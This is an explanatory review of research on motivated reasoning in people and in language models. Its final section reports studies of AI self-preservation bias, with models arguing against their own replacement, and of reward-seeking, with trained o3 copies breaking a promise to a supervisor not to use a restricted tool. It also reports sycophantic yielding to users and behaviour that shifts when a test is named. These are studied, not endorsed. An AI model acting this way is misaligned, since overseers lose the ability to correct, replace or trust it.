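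After each judgment, participants saw a signal, TRUE or FALSE, that they knew was right two times in three. Later they judged every statement again. Someone who was 60% confident that a statement was true and then saw TRUE should have ended at 75%, because such a signal doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3. If she reported 80%, she had raised her estimate 5 points too much. Political bias would mean adjusting too much after welcome signals and too little after unwelcome ones.

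Participants with higher scores on the cognitive reflection test ended closer to the benchmark, although the association was small. They also moved further than low scorers after welcome signals and less far after unwelcome ones. But they seemed more partisan only by comparison, because low scorers gave too much weight to unwelcome signals and too little to welcome ones, while high scorers' errors did not clearly favour either side. Without a benchmark, the difference between the groups would have looked like strong support for the idea that reflective people are more biased.

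In a second study, about 1,000 people estimated how reliable the signals were as they went along, instead of being told. This time they generally changed their minds less than their own estimates implied they should. High scorers again came closer to the benchmark, and they responded about equally to welcome and unwelcome signals.

The benchmark takes a person's starting beliefs as given, so it can't detect any wish that shaped the original 60%. The second study's benchmark also relies on each person's own estimate of how reliable the signals are. People gave that estimate just after seeing a signal, so someone who lowered it because she disliked the signal could ignore the signal and still match her benchmark. Tappin and colleagues add that none of their statements concerned a dispute as entrenched as gun control. A single word on a screen also gives a clever person very little to argue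 with, so these studies are a better guide to how people weigh simple evidence than to how they treat a long argument.

### News headlines

The best evidence that ability adds to bias comes from research on news. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether headlines were true. Like Hubeny and colleagues, they used signal detection theory to measure accuracy and bias separately. They used the term "motivated reflection" for the possibility that analytical thinkers lower their standards more than other people do for headlines that suit their party.

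Analytical thinkers, meaning people who did well on the cognitive reflection test, were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.66 on the model's scale. People in general were more willing to accept congenial headlines, an effect of 0.29. This tendency was also stronger among analytical thinkers, by an estimated 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.24.

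Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is modest and large studies with representative samples have not found it. Studies of headlines also disagree. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that Pennycook and Rand, and Ross and colleagues, found no sign of motivated reasoning among analytical thinkers, while Calvillo and Smelter found the opposite. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* summarises work by Batailler and colleagues, who used signal detection theory and found no motivated reflection.

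Prior beliefs are also a more serious problem here than with tables. Nobody can tell from a headline alone whether it is true, so readers must rely on what they already know about the people and parties involved. Analytical readers who follow politics closely may have firmer expectations, which would shift their answers in the same direction as party loyalty. Headlines that suit a reader's politics may also be more familiar, and in the pooled data familiarity made people much more likely to call a headline true.

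### Where ability might still add bias

A recent European study found no overall effect of ability on the size of the gap, but it found an exception. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave a 16-question news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. One question asked British participants whether Muslims made up more than 20% of the country's population (they did not). The researchers paid participants a little for correct answers, which gave them a reason not to answer merely out of loyalty. They measured ability with a test of abstract visual puzzles and by level of education.

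Participants were right 18 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their views. When it did not, they were right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. People who did better on the puzzles were more accurate in both cases, by about one percentage point for each extra puzzle solved, so the gap stayed the same. More education also raised accuracy in both cases and, if anything, narrowed the gap slightly.

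The exception was a set of questions involving conspiracy theories about science and public health. On these, the gap was larger among more educated people, who were not much more accurate overall. Participants later retook the quiz with a hint for each question, and the hints were right 75% of the time. They were reluctant to give up congenial answers, and on the science questions, people who had done well on the puzzles were more reluctant.

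Cefala and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the strength of people's opinions. More educated participants held stronger views on these science questions, perhaps because such views matter more to their identity. If that is right, they had a stronger motive to reach a particular conclusion, rather than more skill at reasoning toward it. The toy model did not include this possibility because it varied ability and kept motive fixed.

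The study cannot separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs any better than the others can. It classed an answer as congenial if it matched a participant's opinions on the issue, not a party's position, so prior beliefs may account for much of the 18-point gap. The authors acknowledge this, and their theory allows for both sources of bias. They also suggest that the gap was larger than in earlier research because their questions were harder. This fits the British prayer-room experiment, in which the bias shrank once participants could see the percentages.

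Older research on intelligence gives little reason to expect a strong link in either direction. In studies spanning more than a decade, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, with several colleagues, found that people of greater cognitive ability were neither more nor less prone to myside bias. Scores on American college entrance exams, which correlate with both numeracy and intelligence, were unrelated to many of the biases they examined.

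The congeniality gap in the original finding has held up in most of these studies, though not in the one on COVID-19. The evidence that ability enlarges the gap is limited to a small effect in judgments of headlines and a few questions about contested science. Greater ability also doesn't seem to make people worse at recognising unwelcome truths. Numerate Americans read uncongenial tables more accurately than other Americans did, and Europeans who did well on the puzzles answered more of the uncongenial questions correctly. This counts against the idea that clever people mostly use their skill to explain such truths away. But ability did not reliably narrow the gap either, so a person can become a much better reasoner and still be as partial as before.

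## Are people who are good at moral reasoning better at moral judgment?

People who are good with numbers are more likely to interpret a table about gun bans correctly. It is less clear what reasoning skill contributes to judgments of right and wrong, and one influential theory, presented in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001), holds that reasoning seldom produces those judgments. The paper begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on a trip to France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention the risk of inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story describes no such harm. Many finally say that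 they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Haidt's explanation is the social intuitionist model. In this model, a moral intuition is a judgment of good or bad that appears in the mind suddenly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort, and usually starts after the judgment has been made.

In Haidt's model, the woman in the quarrel over the houseguests sees her partner's friends on the sofa and feels at once that she is entitled to send them away. When he objects, she searches for arguments that support what she already thinks. She then puts these arguments to a friend. Haidt proposes that if they persuade the friend, they do so more by prompting a new intuition, such as a flash of sympathy, than by their logic. The friend may also take her side without hearing any argument, because people tend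 to agree with those they like.

Haidt allows for two other routes, which he thinks are rarer. The woman might reason her way to a different verdict by logic alone, most likely if her first intuition was weak and she had mental capacity to spare. Or she might imagine the evening from the guests' side and feel a second intuition that competes with the first. In this model, reasoning changes moral judgments mostly when people reason with each other, while someone thinking alone is more likely to defend their first intuition than to weigh it impartially.

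However, people in Haidt's model defend whichever intuition comes first, as a lawyer defends whichever client comes in. If the woman had first felt shame, she would have found arguments against herself in the same way. The model therefore predicts a great deal of rationalization, but a congeniality gap only where people's wishes influence their intuitions. Haidt thinks they often do, because people want to get along with their friends and to protect their picture of themselves and the world.

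Some of Haidt's evidence comes from interviews in which Americans and Brazilians heard about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about how much watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. But the researchers wrote these stories so that the usual reasons for calling an act wrong would not apply. Ordinary disputes involve plenty of relevant reasons, and people's verdicts may depend on them more. Haidt offers his model as a plausible alternative that has not been established, and he means it to describe how people judge, not how they should.

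### The case for reasoning

Haidt was arguing against a tradition led by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas with moral claims on both sides. In the best known, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg described six levels of increasing sophistication in how people handle such problems. Children at first judge an action by what happens to them. As their thinking matures, they learn to see a situation from other people's perspectives, which leads them first to conventional morality and then to principles by which they can criticise convention. Kohlberg wrote that "the moral force in personality is cognitive." In his account, emotion plays a part in moral judgment, but reasoning directs it.

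Kohlberg was mainly interested in how people justified their answers, and two people at the same level could disagree about what Heinz should do. A high score therefore shows that someone argues in a sophisticated way, which a skilled rationalizer might also do. Haidt also objects that an interviewer who challenges every answer forces people to reason far more than they normally would.

Several philosophers accept that intuition usually comes first but still give reasoning an important role. Peter Singer argues that we should distrust some intuitions once we understand where they came from. If evolution explains why people recoil more from killing someone with their bare hands than from killing by remote means, then that reaction is poor evidence that the two acts differ morally. Joshua Greene compares intuition to a camera's automatic settings and reasoning to its manual mode. He argues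 that intuition works well in familiar situations, but new problems call for slower thought. Peter Railton defends intuition, arguing that it can improve with experience, as a driver's sense of the road does. On his view, reflecting on past cases may be part of how it improves.

These views imply that thinking about reasons can change a verdict as well as justify it. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises three experiments in which the psychologists Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski tested this with 165, 249 and 503 participants. They asked participants to judge 48 dilemmas, telling some to think about the reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. The dilemmas varied in the harms and benefits involved and in whether a moral norm forbade or required the action, so the researchers could estimate separately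 how much each consideration influenced people's answers.

In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms such as "do not lie" and "help those in need". The third experiment added a group who reflected on their intuitions, and their sensitivity did not increase. Time spent on the dilemmas did not explain the result. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Haidt, on which private reasoning merely follows the verdict. The experiments do not show how often people reason this way without being told to.

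It also doesn't show that their judgments improved. Greene's theory links reflection with attention to consequences, but thinking about reasons increased that attention in only one of the three experiments. A consequentialist might say that the participants' judgments got worse. The researchers also didn't control which reasons people thought of, so some participants may have found a familiar rule easier to cite than a calculation of costs and benefits.

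### Choosing a principle to fit the verdict

A moral principle is supposed to apply regardless of who is involved. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people pick the principle that supports the verdict they prefer. Its dilemmas set consequentialism, the view that acts are right to the degree that they produce good outcomes, against the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm.

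In the first experiment, 88 students in California read about someone who pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people on a bus. Half read that the victim was Tyrone Payton and that the passengers belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The other half read about Chip Ellsworth III and the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to assume Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Liberal students endorsed consequentialism more when Chip died than when Tyrone did, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. A second experiment, with 176 people and an overcrowded lifeboat, produced the same pattern. Of the participants the researchers asked, 92% said the man's race would not have changed their answers.

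Conservatives also showed a bias, in an experiment about the Iraq War. They were more willing to accept unintended civilian deaths for a greater good when American troops killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference. The two versions differed in who attacked as well as who died, so some conservatives may have been judging the attackers' causes rather than the victims. The race experiments have less of this problem, especially the lifeboat one, which changed only a name.

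Uhlmann and colleagues then tested whether the liberal students believed that race should count, for instance because of past injustice. They gave another 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other. Every student said that race should not matter, and their answers to the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. But liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both. The principle they applied to both men depended on which name they had seen first, so someone who checked only for consistency would have found almost nothing wrong.

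Uhlmann and colleagues also tried to create a preference instead of relying on the ones people already had. They had 92 students unscramble sentences containing either words such as "flag" and "loyal" or words such as "diversity" and "equal", then read the war story. The patriotic words raised acceptance of Iraqi deaths from 3.59 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale. This result deserves less weight than the others because it only just reached statistical significance and many experiments of this kind have since failed to replicate.

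The studies give good reason to think that people sometimes fit their principles to their verdicts, though the samples were small. We can't tell from them whether skilled reasoners do this more, because nobody measured the participants' reasoning ability.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Professional philosophers are an obvious group to check for the benefits of reasoning skill. They do better than other people on the cognitive reflection test, and philosophy graduate students are better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. Many philosophers rely on this in what *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) calls the expertise defence. They argue that even if irrelevant details sway ordinary people's intuitions about moral cases, trained philosophers should be harder to sway.

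Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, put this to the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other fields. Participants judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. (Some participants saw a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor instead.)

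The order of the cases made a large difference. Only 24% of those who saw Switch first rated Switch and Push as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly, but people who have accepted the switch still condemn the push. The order affected the philosophers about as much as the other academics, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups.

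The wording of the options also affected participants' choices. They chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% when the same options described how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Responding to the wording may be reasonable if "200 people will be saved" is taken to mean "at least 200", but philosophers who know these puzzles should realise that the numbers are exact.

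Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases. They were less likely to rate the cases as equal, so the extra thought did affect their judgments, but order and wording influenced them as much as they influenced the other participants.

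Nobody has a stake in seeing Push before Switch, so these errors are not motivated. They show that training can leave a bias in place. If training made the bias worse, the effect would be larger among experts. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics did shift more than other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26% rated the cases as equal when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. But the analysis included only 99 specialists, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and it was one of eleven such comparisons.

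The best hint that expertise adds to rationalization comes from an earlier experiment, but the finding did not replicate. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), participants judged the boxcar cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. The order seems to have changed their verdicts on the cases, and they then seem to have adopted a principle to match. Other participants did not shift on this principle, although they did on another. In the 2015 study, the philosophers' endorsement was 59% in one order and 62% in the other.

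Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe work by Tobia and colleagues that bears more closely on self-interest. The studies tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. Philosophers' judgments differed about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. Again, training did not remove the bias, and there is no sign that it enlarged it.

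### How ethicists behave

If ethicists are better at moral judgment, it might show in how they live. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about things like voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. The researchers could check some of the answers. According to the news site BioEdge, ethicists replied to 62% of emails from students and non-philosophers to 58%, not a significant difference. Professors in all three groups who claimed to answer at least 98% of such emails had answered about 64% of the ones the researchers sent.

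Other comparisons by the same researchers covered stealing library books, rudeness at conferences and joining the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. *The Behavior of Ethicists* concludes that ethicists behave, on average, indistinguishably from other professors. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors, which also found that ethicists behaved no better overall. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see such findings as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over what people do.

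This finding is about conduct, though, and people's conduct can be worse than their judgment. In the American survey, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in the share who had eaten meat at the previous evening's meal. Ethicists who wanted to justify eating meat would have had reason to conclude that it was acceptable, but many condemned it.

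On this topic, then, experts tend to reach a less convenient conclusion, which is hard to explain as rationalization. Their expertise may not be the cause, since people who already worry about animals may be more likely to study ethics.

### Teaching students about meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether moral argument changes people by choosing which students heard it in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read and debated for 50 minutes an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. These students could also watch a film that included footage of factory farms. The other groups studied an argument for giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first set of students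 to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel, who had studied the ethics professors, expected no detectable change.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students showed that, contrary to Schwitzgebel's expectation, meat purchases fell modestly among those who had studied the topic. They did not fall among the rest.

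In the first study, all the teachers in the meat groups were vegetarians, and the film might have caused most of the effect. So Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, ran a second study of 730 students, in which most of the teachers ate meat and only half of the groups saw the film. They had receipts for 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students who had not taken the courses.

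| Group | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat ethics | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| First study, charity | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Second study, meat ethics with film | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Second study, meat ethics without film | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Second study, no instruction | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The fall among students who did not see the film was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only purchases of $4.99 or more, which are more likely to be full meals. The evidence on opinion is stronger. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% afterwards, and the film made no detectable difference. If persuasion works mainly by triggering new feelings, as Haidt proposes, pictures of suffering animals should have changed opinion more than a calm discussion did.

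Still, the students read one side's argument and discussed it with a teacher and about 20 classmates rather than reasoning alone, so the result also fits Haidt's claim that reasoning works mostly between people. Their opinions were also only weakly related to their conduct. In the first study, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical had a correlation of −0.13 with the share of a student's later purchases that contained meat. The researchers did not test whether the better reasoners in the class changed their minds more.

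Another experiment, in economics classes at Occidental College, had a similar effect with different arguments. Students who heard about the climate and health effects of meat cut it from about 58% of their purchases to about 54%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say this effect faded over the academic year, but the team that ran the experiment, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, later reported a lasting reduction in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023).

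These studies show that ordinary teaching can lead people to accept an inconvenient conclusion, at least when the inconvenience is only having to choose a different lunch. The charity groups in the first Riverside study read Singer's argument for a more demanding conclusion, that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards, they were less inclined than the students who had studied meat to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries, with average answers of −0.33 and 0.04 respectively on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that the students may have resented the challenge or realized for the first time how much they would have to give up.

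## Do language models reason toward welcome conclusions, and does more thinking help?

A language model has no luxuries to give up if it accepts an argument against them, and no friends or customers to lose, so it is not obvious what could make one conclusion more welcome to it than another. The motive might come from a prompt that assigns it a persona, such as a voter with a party to defend, from a user who reveals which answer she hopes for, or from training that rewarded certain kinds of answer. Researchers can test each possibility by changing the supposed source of the motive while keeping the facts the same.

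### Political cues and personas

Pate and colleagues began with models that had no assigned persona. They gave ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen the texts and questions from four published experiments on political motivated reasoning, which had 8,558 participants in all. In one experiment, Americans read about a 2007 energy law. Some were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which gave them a motive to reach a particular conclusion, and they agreed with their party more than those who were not told this. The other three experiments used different cues, on topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

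If the models reasoned as people do, their support for each policy should have risen and fallen across conditions in roughly the same order as people's, but mostly it didn't. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 when they match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The highest value for any model was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment, and only 3 of the 22 values that Pate and colleagues could calculate were statistically significant. Asking some of the models to explain their answers did not produce the human pattern either.

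This is only weak evidence that models are impartial. A reminder about party affiliation affects people because they have a party to justify, and a model without a persona has none. Many of the models also declined to answer whether they supported a policy, so their responses don't show which way they would have leaned. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four experiments, and the reasoning models declined more often than the others.

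Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivation in a model may depend heavily on its persona, citing earlier studies in which models assigned a political affiliation or occupation showed something like motivated reasoning. However, when they gave some models the demographic profiles of the people in one of the four experiments, the models' answers still did not follow the human pattern. A persona can apparently bias a model without making it respond to political cues as a person of that description would.

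### The user's stated view

Many people who ask a chatbot for advice tell it what they already think, though few assign it a persona. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stated belief changes a model's answer. A typical prompt began "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified" and then asked whether abortion is totally justified, yes or no. Other versions stated the opposite belief or asked the opposite question. The researchers wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity, and ran each one ten times on six models. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief.

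When a prompt only states a belief, a matching prompt states the opposite, so a model that always gave its own opinion would agree with the user exactly half the time. The design therefore needs no answer key. Agreement stayed close to half, ranging from 43% to 57% across the topics, and was significantly above 50% on four of them: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War.

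The real tilt may be a little larger, because Adas and colleagues included noncommittal answers in the total. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the user 50.3% of the time, disagreed 42.1% of the time and gave no definite answer in the remaining cases. About 54% of its definite answers therefore agreed with the user.

Explicit instructions had a much stronger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer the instruction favoured 59% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. Even when the question was whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, 75% of answers followed the instruction. Some models brought in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles add up to a different total. That argument takes a fair amount of geometry, so here knowledge made the requested answer easier to defend. Someone who asks for one side's reasons should expect to get them, but these prompts also asked for a verdict,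 and the verdict changed too.

Adas and colleagues could adjust the reasoning effort of three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. The results at medium and high effort were nearly identical. The researchers did not run these models with reasoning switched off, so the comparison can't show whether some reasoning is better than none.

An argument may sway a model more than a stated belief does. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. One was whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. They then reminded each model of its answer, presented a persuasive argument for a different position, and asked again. Models closed 30% to 50% of the distance on average when the new position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points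 away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted such a distant position in 157 trials.

A model that always agreed would have moved toward every view it was given, so this behaviour looks more human than sycophantic. It may be reasonable, since a good argument for a nearby view deserves some weight. The pattern did not appear on a small set of factual questions, and one model, Qwen 3.7 Max, did not move toward the wrong answers at all. Models also tended to give a position more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. A model's verdict may therefore depend on consistency with its earlier statements, separately from what the user wants.

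Users can also put pressure on a model by repeating themselves. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered a question with reasoning switched off, and a scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The researchers counted how often the model had adopted the user's answer by the end, excluding conversations in which it had agreed from the start.

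| Type of question | Share of conversations in which the model adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where the model must combine many clues | 29.7% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. The type of question mattered most. The models rarely gave way when they could easily check the user's claim, or when training had taught them to stay neutral, as on policy. Neither was true of personal choices. Endorsing a personal choice is often the right response, so the 77% is not an error rate. But a user who wants support for such a decision can usually get it by asking a few times.

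### What training rewards

Training can give a model a tendency that no prompt mentions. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that when that tendency conflicts with later instructions, a model may write reasoning that justifies following its training instead.

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model. The model could earn high scores by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two usually produce the same behavior, because developers try to build graders that reward what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

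They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy further on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that could not be finished without a restricted tool, and the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

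The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite difference, because each set of documents said that the leadership preferred whichever of the two the grader did not reward.

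The researchers found a similar trend with preferences that have no moral content, such as the grader's preference for one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed comparatively little.

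Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to giving a model a directional goal. Both copies had the same task, and whether they kept their word depended largely on what they believed about the reward. The training run was also meant to improve the model's capabilities, so capability and dependence on reward increased together.

Applying these results to moral advice requires a further inference. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to favour agreement, as Yang and colleagues note. If a model learned to seek high ratings, it could therefore favour the conclusion its user wants. But Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty rather than personal advice, and they stress that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. The model snapshots they tested had also not gone through safety training. They also cite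 Anthropic's report that a newer model, Fable 5, increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour.

### Thinking budgets and managers' decisions

If a chain of thought works like a careful second look, a model's biases should shrink as it thinks longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, seven models and 12,350 requests.

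The scenarios covered six biases, with five scenarios for each bias. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Every scenario had a plain version and a version with a manipulation, such as an added number, and the models answered both on a numbered scale. The bias score is the average shift between the two versions as a share of the scale's range, so a move from 5 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 11 scores 0.1. A positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do.

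Kraishan paired reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, or with the same model with thinking switched off. The reasoning models were no less biased. The average size of the shift in their answers, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 larger, a difference that may be due to chance (p = .157). No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more reasoning tokens, the word fragments that make up a chain of thought.

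Most of the biases ran in the opposite direction to people's. Only anchoring ran in the human direction, with a score of 0.16. The framing effect, which swayed philosophers when the options described deaths instead of lives saved, was reversed at −0.34. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course because one has already invested in it) also leaned away from the human direction in all seven models. But each of those three was tested with only five scenarios, so the results could reflect those particular scenarios.

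A reversed bias is still a bias, because an irrelevant detail still changes the answer. A chatbot that always sided against the user would have a negative congeniality gap, but it would be no fairer than one that always sided with the user. Kraishan suggests that models may overcorrect because developers trained them so heavily to sound rational, but the experiment did not test this.

A simple instruction to restate every number before answering seemed to reduce anchoring slightly. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios tested, but the average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result just missed statistical significance.

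In these scenarios, extra thinking did not remove some familiar errors of judgment. This does not show that it fails to curb motivated reasoning, because nothing in the scenarios made one answer especially welcome to the user. None of the scenarios was about morality, either.

### Where more thinking reduced bias

Other experiments found large benefits. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested how nine models revise a conclusion when new facts arrive. For example, a model might be told that kitylus are normally atool and be given one particular kitylu, so it should conclude that this kitylu is atool. If a later message reveals that this kitylu is an exception, the model should withdraw its conclusion. The words are invented so that the model can't rely on facts about real animals from its training, and a program works out the correct answer at every step.

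The researchers measured confirmation bias as the difference between a model's accuracy when a new fact supported its current answer and its accuracy when the fact overturned it. This resembles the congeniality gap, except that the favoured conclusion is the answer the model has just given. On problems about general rules and exceptions, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 percentage points without thinking and 1 point with it. On problems about categories and subcategories, the gap fell from 30 points to 7. Thinking also raised the model's overall accuracy.

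Thinking was neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap, though. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4 that were not classed as reasoning models had gaps below 10 points on the first set of problems, although a third version's gap rose from about zero to 26 points when the researchers changed the order of two questions. GPT-5 Mini is a reasoning model, yet its gap was 67 points. It correctly labelled 95% of the overturning facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. This resembles the way a person can understand unwelcome evidence and still keep her opinion. The model might also have judged the weakened conclusion still likely enough for a "yes". If so, part of the gap would come from a different standard of proof.

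Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models something closer to a personal stake. Each of 23 models read 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on standard tests. The model played the current system in one version of each scenario and the proposed replacement in the other. The test scores were the same in both versions. The company's best choice can't depend on which system is giving the advice, so a model contradicts itself if it recommends keeping the current system when playing that system but recommends the replacement when playing the replacement.

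Most of the models contradicted themselves in more than 40% of scenarios. When cast as the system facing replacement, they often raised costs and risks of switching that the scenario did not mention. When cast as the proposed replacement, they dismissed the same costs and called the new system's small improvement vital. The contradictions were most common when the new system was less than two points better, which left more room for argument. When a model with no role compared the systems, its verdicts usually matched those of the proposed replacement, so the inconsistency came mainly from systems that resisted being replaced.

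More thinking reduced self-contradiction here. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contradicted itself in 69.8% of scenarios at low reasoning effort, 54.8% at medium effort and 37.9% at high effort. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B cut its rate from 85.6% to 41.6%. These comparisons are more informative than comparisons between different models because they hold the model fixed. GPT-5.2 scored highest on a test of scientific knowledge but still contradicted itself 61% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

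However, a model can be consistent without reasoning well. In a second test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in at least half of the trials against nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. It may have been deferring to the challenger instead of weighing the evidence. The roles also existed only in the prompt, so a biased model may have been playing the part it was given. A model that thinks for longer may also be more likely to realize what the test is about. When the researchers added "This is an evaluation", one thinking model's rate fell from 33% to 20%, though its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

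The evidence on pressure from users also mostly favours thinking. Yang and colleagues repeated their conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort. On the hardest logic puzzles, these models had adopted the user's wrong answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations without reasoning, but did so in none with it. Reasoning seems to help more by enabling the models to solve the puzzles than by making them more willing to disagree with the user. Across the eight models without reasoning, the model adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles it could not solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles it could.

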